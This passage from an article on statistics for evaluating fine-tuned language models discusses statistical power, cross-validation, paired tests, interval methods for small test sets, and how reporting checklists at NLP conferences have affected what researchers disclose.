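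Some researchers now state the limits of their experiments. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways to use extra computation when a model answers questions, reports a median standard error of 2.6 points on its 150 paired questions. It concludes that the design can identify differences of about five to six points, which are roughly the smallest that would be statistically significant. The true difference would have to be about 7.3 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

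### Getting more from a small dataset

Cross-validation provides the largest gain in precision because it uses every labelled example for testing. With ten parts, and so ten models per method, these are the smallest gains with 80% power, assuming 10% disagreement and ignoring seed variance:

| Task | Official validation set | Cross-validation on all labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.3 points (277 questions) | 1.7 points (2,767) |
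| WSC | 8.7 points (104) | 3.5 points (658) |
| BoolQ | 1.5 points (3,270) | 0.8 points (12,697) |

These figures are slightly too good, because the ten models share most of their training data and so their errors are not fully independent. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the researcher has to repeat the search within each of the ten rounds to keep tuning separate from testing, a procedure called nested cross-validation. Comparing two methods with 20 trials per search takes 400 trials, not counting repeats with new seeds.

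Choosing a configuration on one set of data and scoring it on another is worth the extra effort when the claim is that a tuned method beats a baseline. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that in most realistic cases no estimator of the best option's true value is always unbiased. An estimator that doesn't overestimate is safer, because it makes a win over the baseline more convincing. Nested cross-validation has this property, because a configuration chosen on other data can't be better on average than the best one available.

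Repeated random splits, as in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, are a simpler alternative that reduces dependence on one lucky split. Earlier studies that *Show Your Work* cites found that reshuffling standard splits lowered scores and sometimes changed the ranking of models. But the test sets overlap, so 30 splits of RTE provide far less information than 30 independent test sets, and dividing the standard deviation by √30 would give an interval that is much too narrow. Repeated splits also take a lot of compute, since 30 trials on each of 30 splits come to 900 trials per model.

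Averaging over several tasks can make a result less precise. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions in each task, the difference in their BoolQ scores has a standard error of 0.55 points. A plain average of BoolQ, RTE and WSC has a standard error of 1.2 points, because WSC's 104 questions count as much as BoolQ's 3,270. Counting every question equally reduces this to 0.52 points, but BoolQ then makes up 90% of the average. An average over tasks is still useful for claims about a range of tasks, if the researcher also reports each task separately. Card and colleagues left the statistical power of such claims to future work.

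Paired tests require nothing extra and are the best default for comparing two finished models. McNemar's exact test is somewhat too cautious when the models disagree on few questions. Kotawala lists the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, as a standard improvement. If two models disagree on five questions and model A wins all five, the mid-p version lowers the p-value from 0.063 to 0.031. This crosses the usual 0.05 threshold, so the researcher has to choose the version before seeing the result.

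McNemar's test compares two particular models and does not account for variation between seeds. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between pairs of runs, is a common way to test scores across seeds. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so it cannot reach significance at the 5% level. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking tool for networks that process graphs, gives a minimum of about 0.375 after correcting for several comparisons. Six pairs are enough to reach significance in a single comparison, and a t-test can reach it with five if the scores are roughly normal.

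### Intervals for small test sets

The usual interval of two standard errors on each side relies on the normal approximation, which fails for small test sets and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 52 of BabyLM's WSC questions correctly, this interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can compute, runs from 93% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also did poorly. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95%. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so extreme scores probably caused much of the error. At typical WSC scores, the choice of interval matters less. For 75 correct answers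 out of 104, the usual interval is 63.5% to 80.7% and the Wilson interval is 62.8% to 79.8%.

Related questions are a bigger problem for WSC. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals of the right width. They also recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions. But Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a Bayesian paired method, apparently the same one, performs worse beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because it draws 10,000 possible values at random and keeps those that fit the data, and fewer fit as the data grow. The method would therefore suit WSC but not RTE.

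After simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 examples, Arawjo also warned against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software automatically chooses a suitable method and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 examples.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues fit a single statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates the sources of variance. In a fine-tuning study, such a model could treat the seed as one more source. Arawjo cautions that such models are hard to fit to small samples, so they suit BoolQ better than WSC.

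### Have checklists changed what researchers report?

*Show Your Work* ends with a reporting checklist that includes most of the items recommended here. Its survey of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, shows how rarely researchers reported some of them:

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
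| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Readers could usually see which settings had won but not how many others had lost, so they couldn't estimate the selection bias.

From 2020, the main conferences in the field required authors to complete a version of this checklist when submitting a paper. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten items that could be compared with the 2018 survey had become more common. The improvement seems to have happened early, because the answers barely changed between the four conferences.

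The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 2018 figures come from researchers who read the papers, whereas the later ones are the authors' own claims. Magnusson and colleagues cite a machine-learning conference where authors said they had included code with 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer reported code for only 27.7%. They also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except for those with "yes" to every question. Some of those authors had probably ticked every box without checking. There was no comparison group without a checklist, so part of the change may have happened anyway.

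Newer evidence suggests that many authors still treat the checklist as a formality. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists that EMNLP published for its accepted papers in 2025. In 15.5% of the main conference papers, authors answered "no" or "not applicable" to a general question and then "yes" to a more specific one that depended on it. (The abstract gives 6%, but the detailed count is 281 of 1,809 papers.) When authors had to explain a "no", 44.9% of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. A short explanation can be adequate, so this is only a rough measure of effort. The section on experiments had the fewest poor explanations.

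The question in that section most relevant to seed variance is whether the paper makes clear if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. An author who trained one model and said so can truthfully answer "yes". The checklist therefore helps readers recognise weak evidence but doesn't require authors to provide stronger evidence.

Formal statistical guidance is also recent. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first public draft. Arawjo welcomes such efforts but notes that they often call for confidence intervals without recommending a method for small samples.
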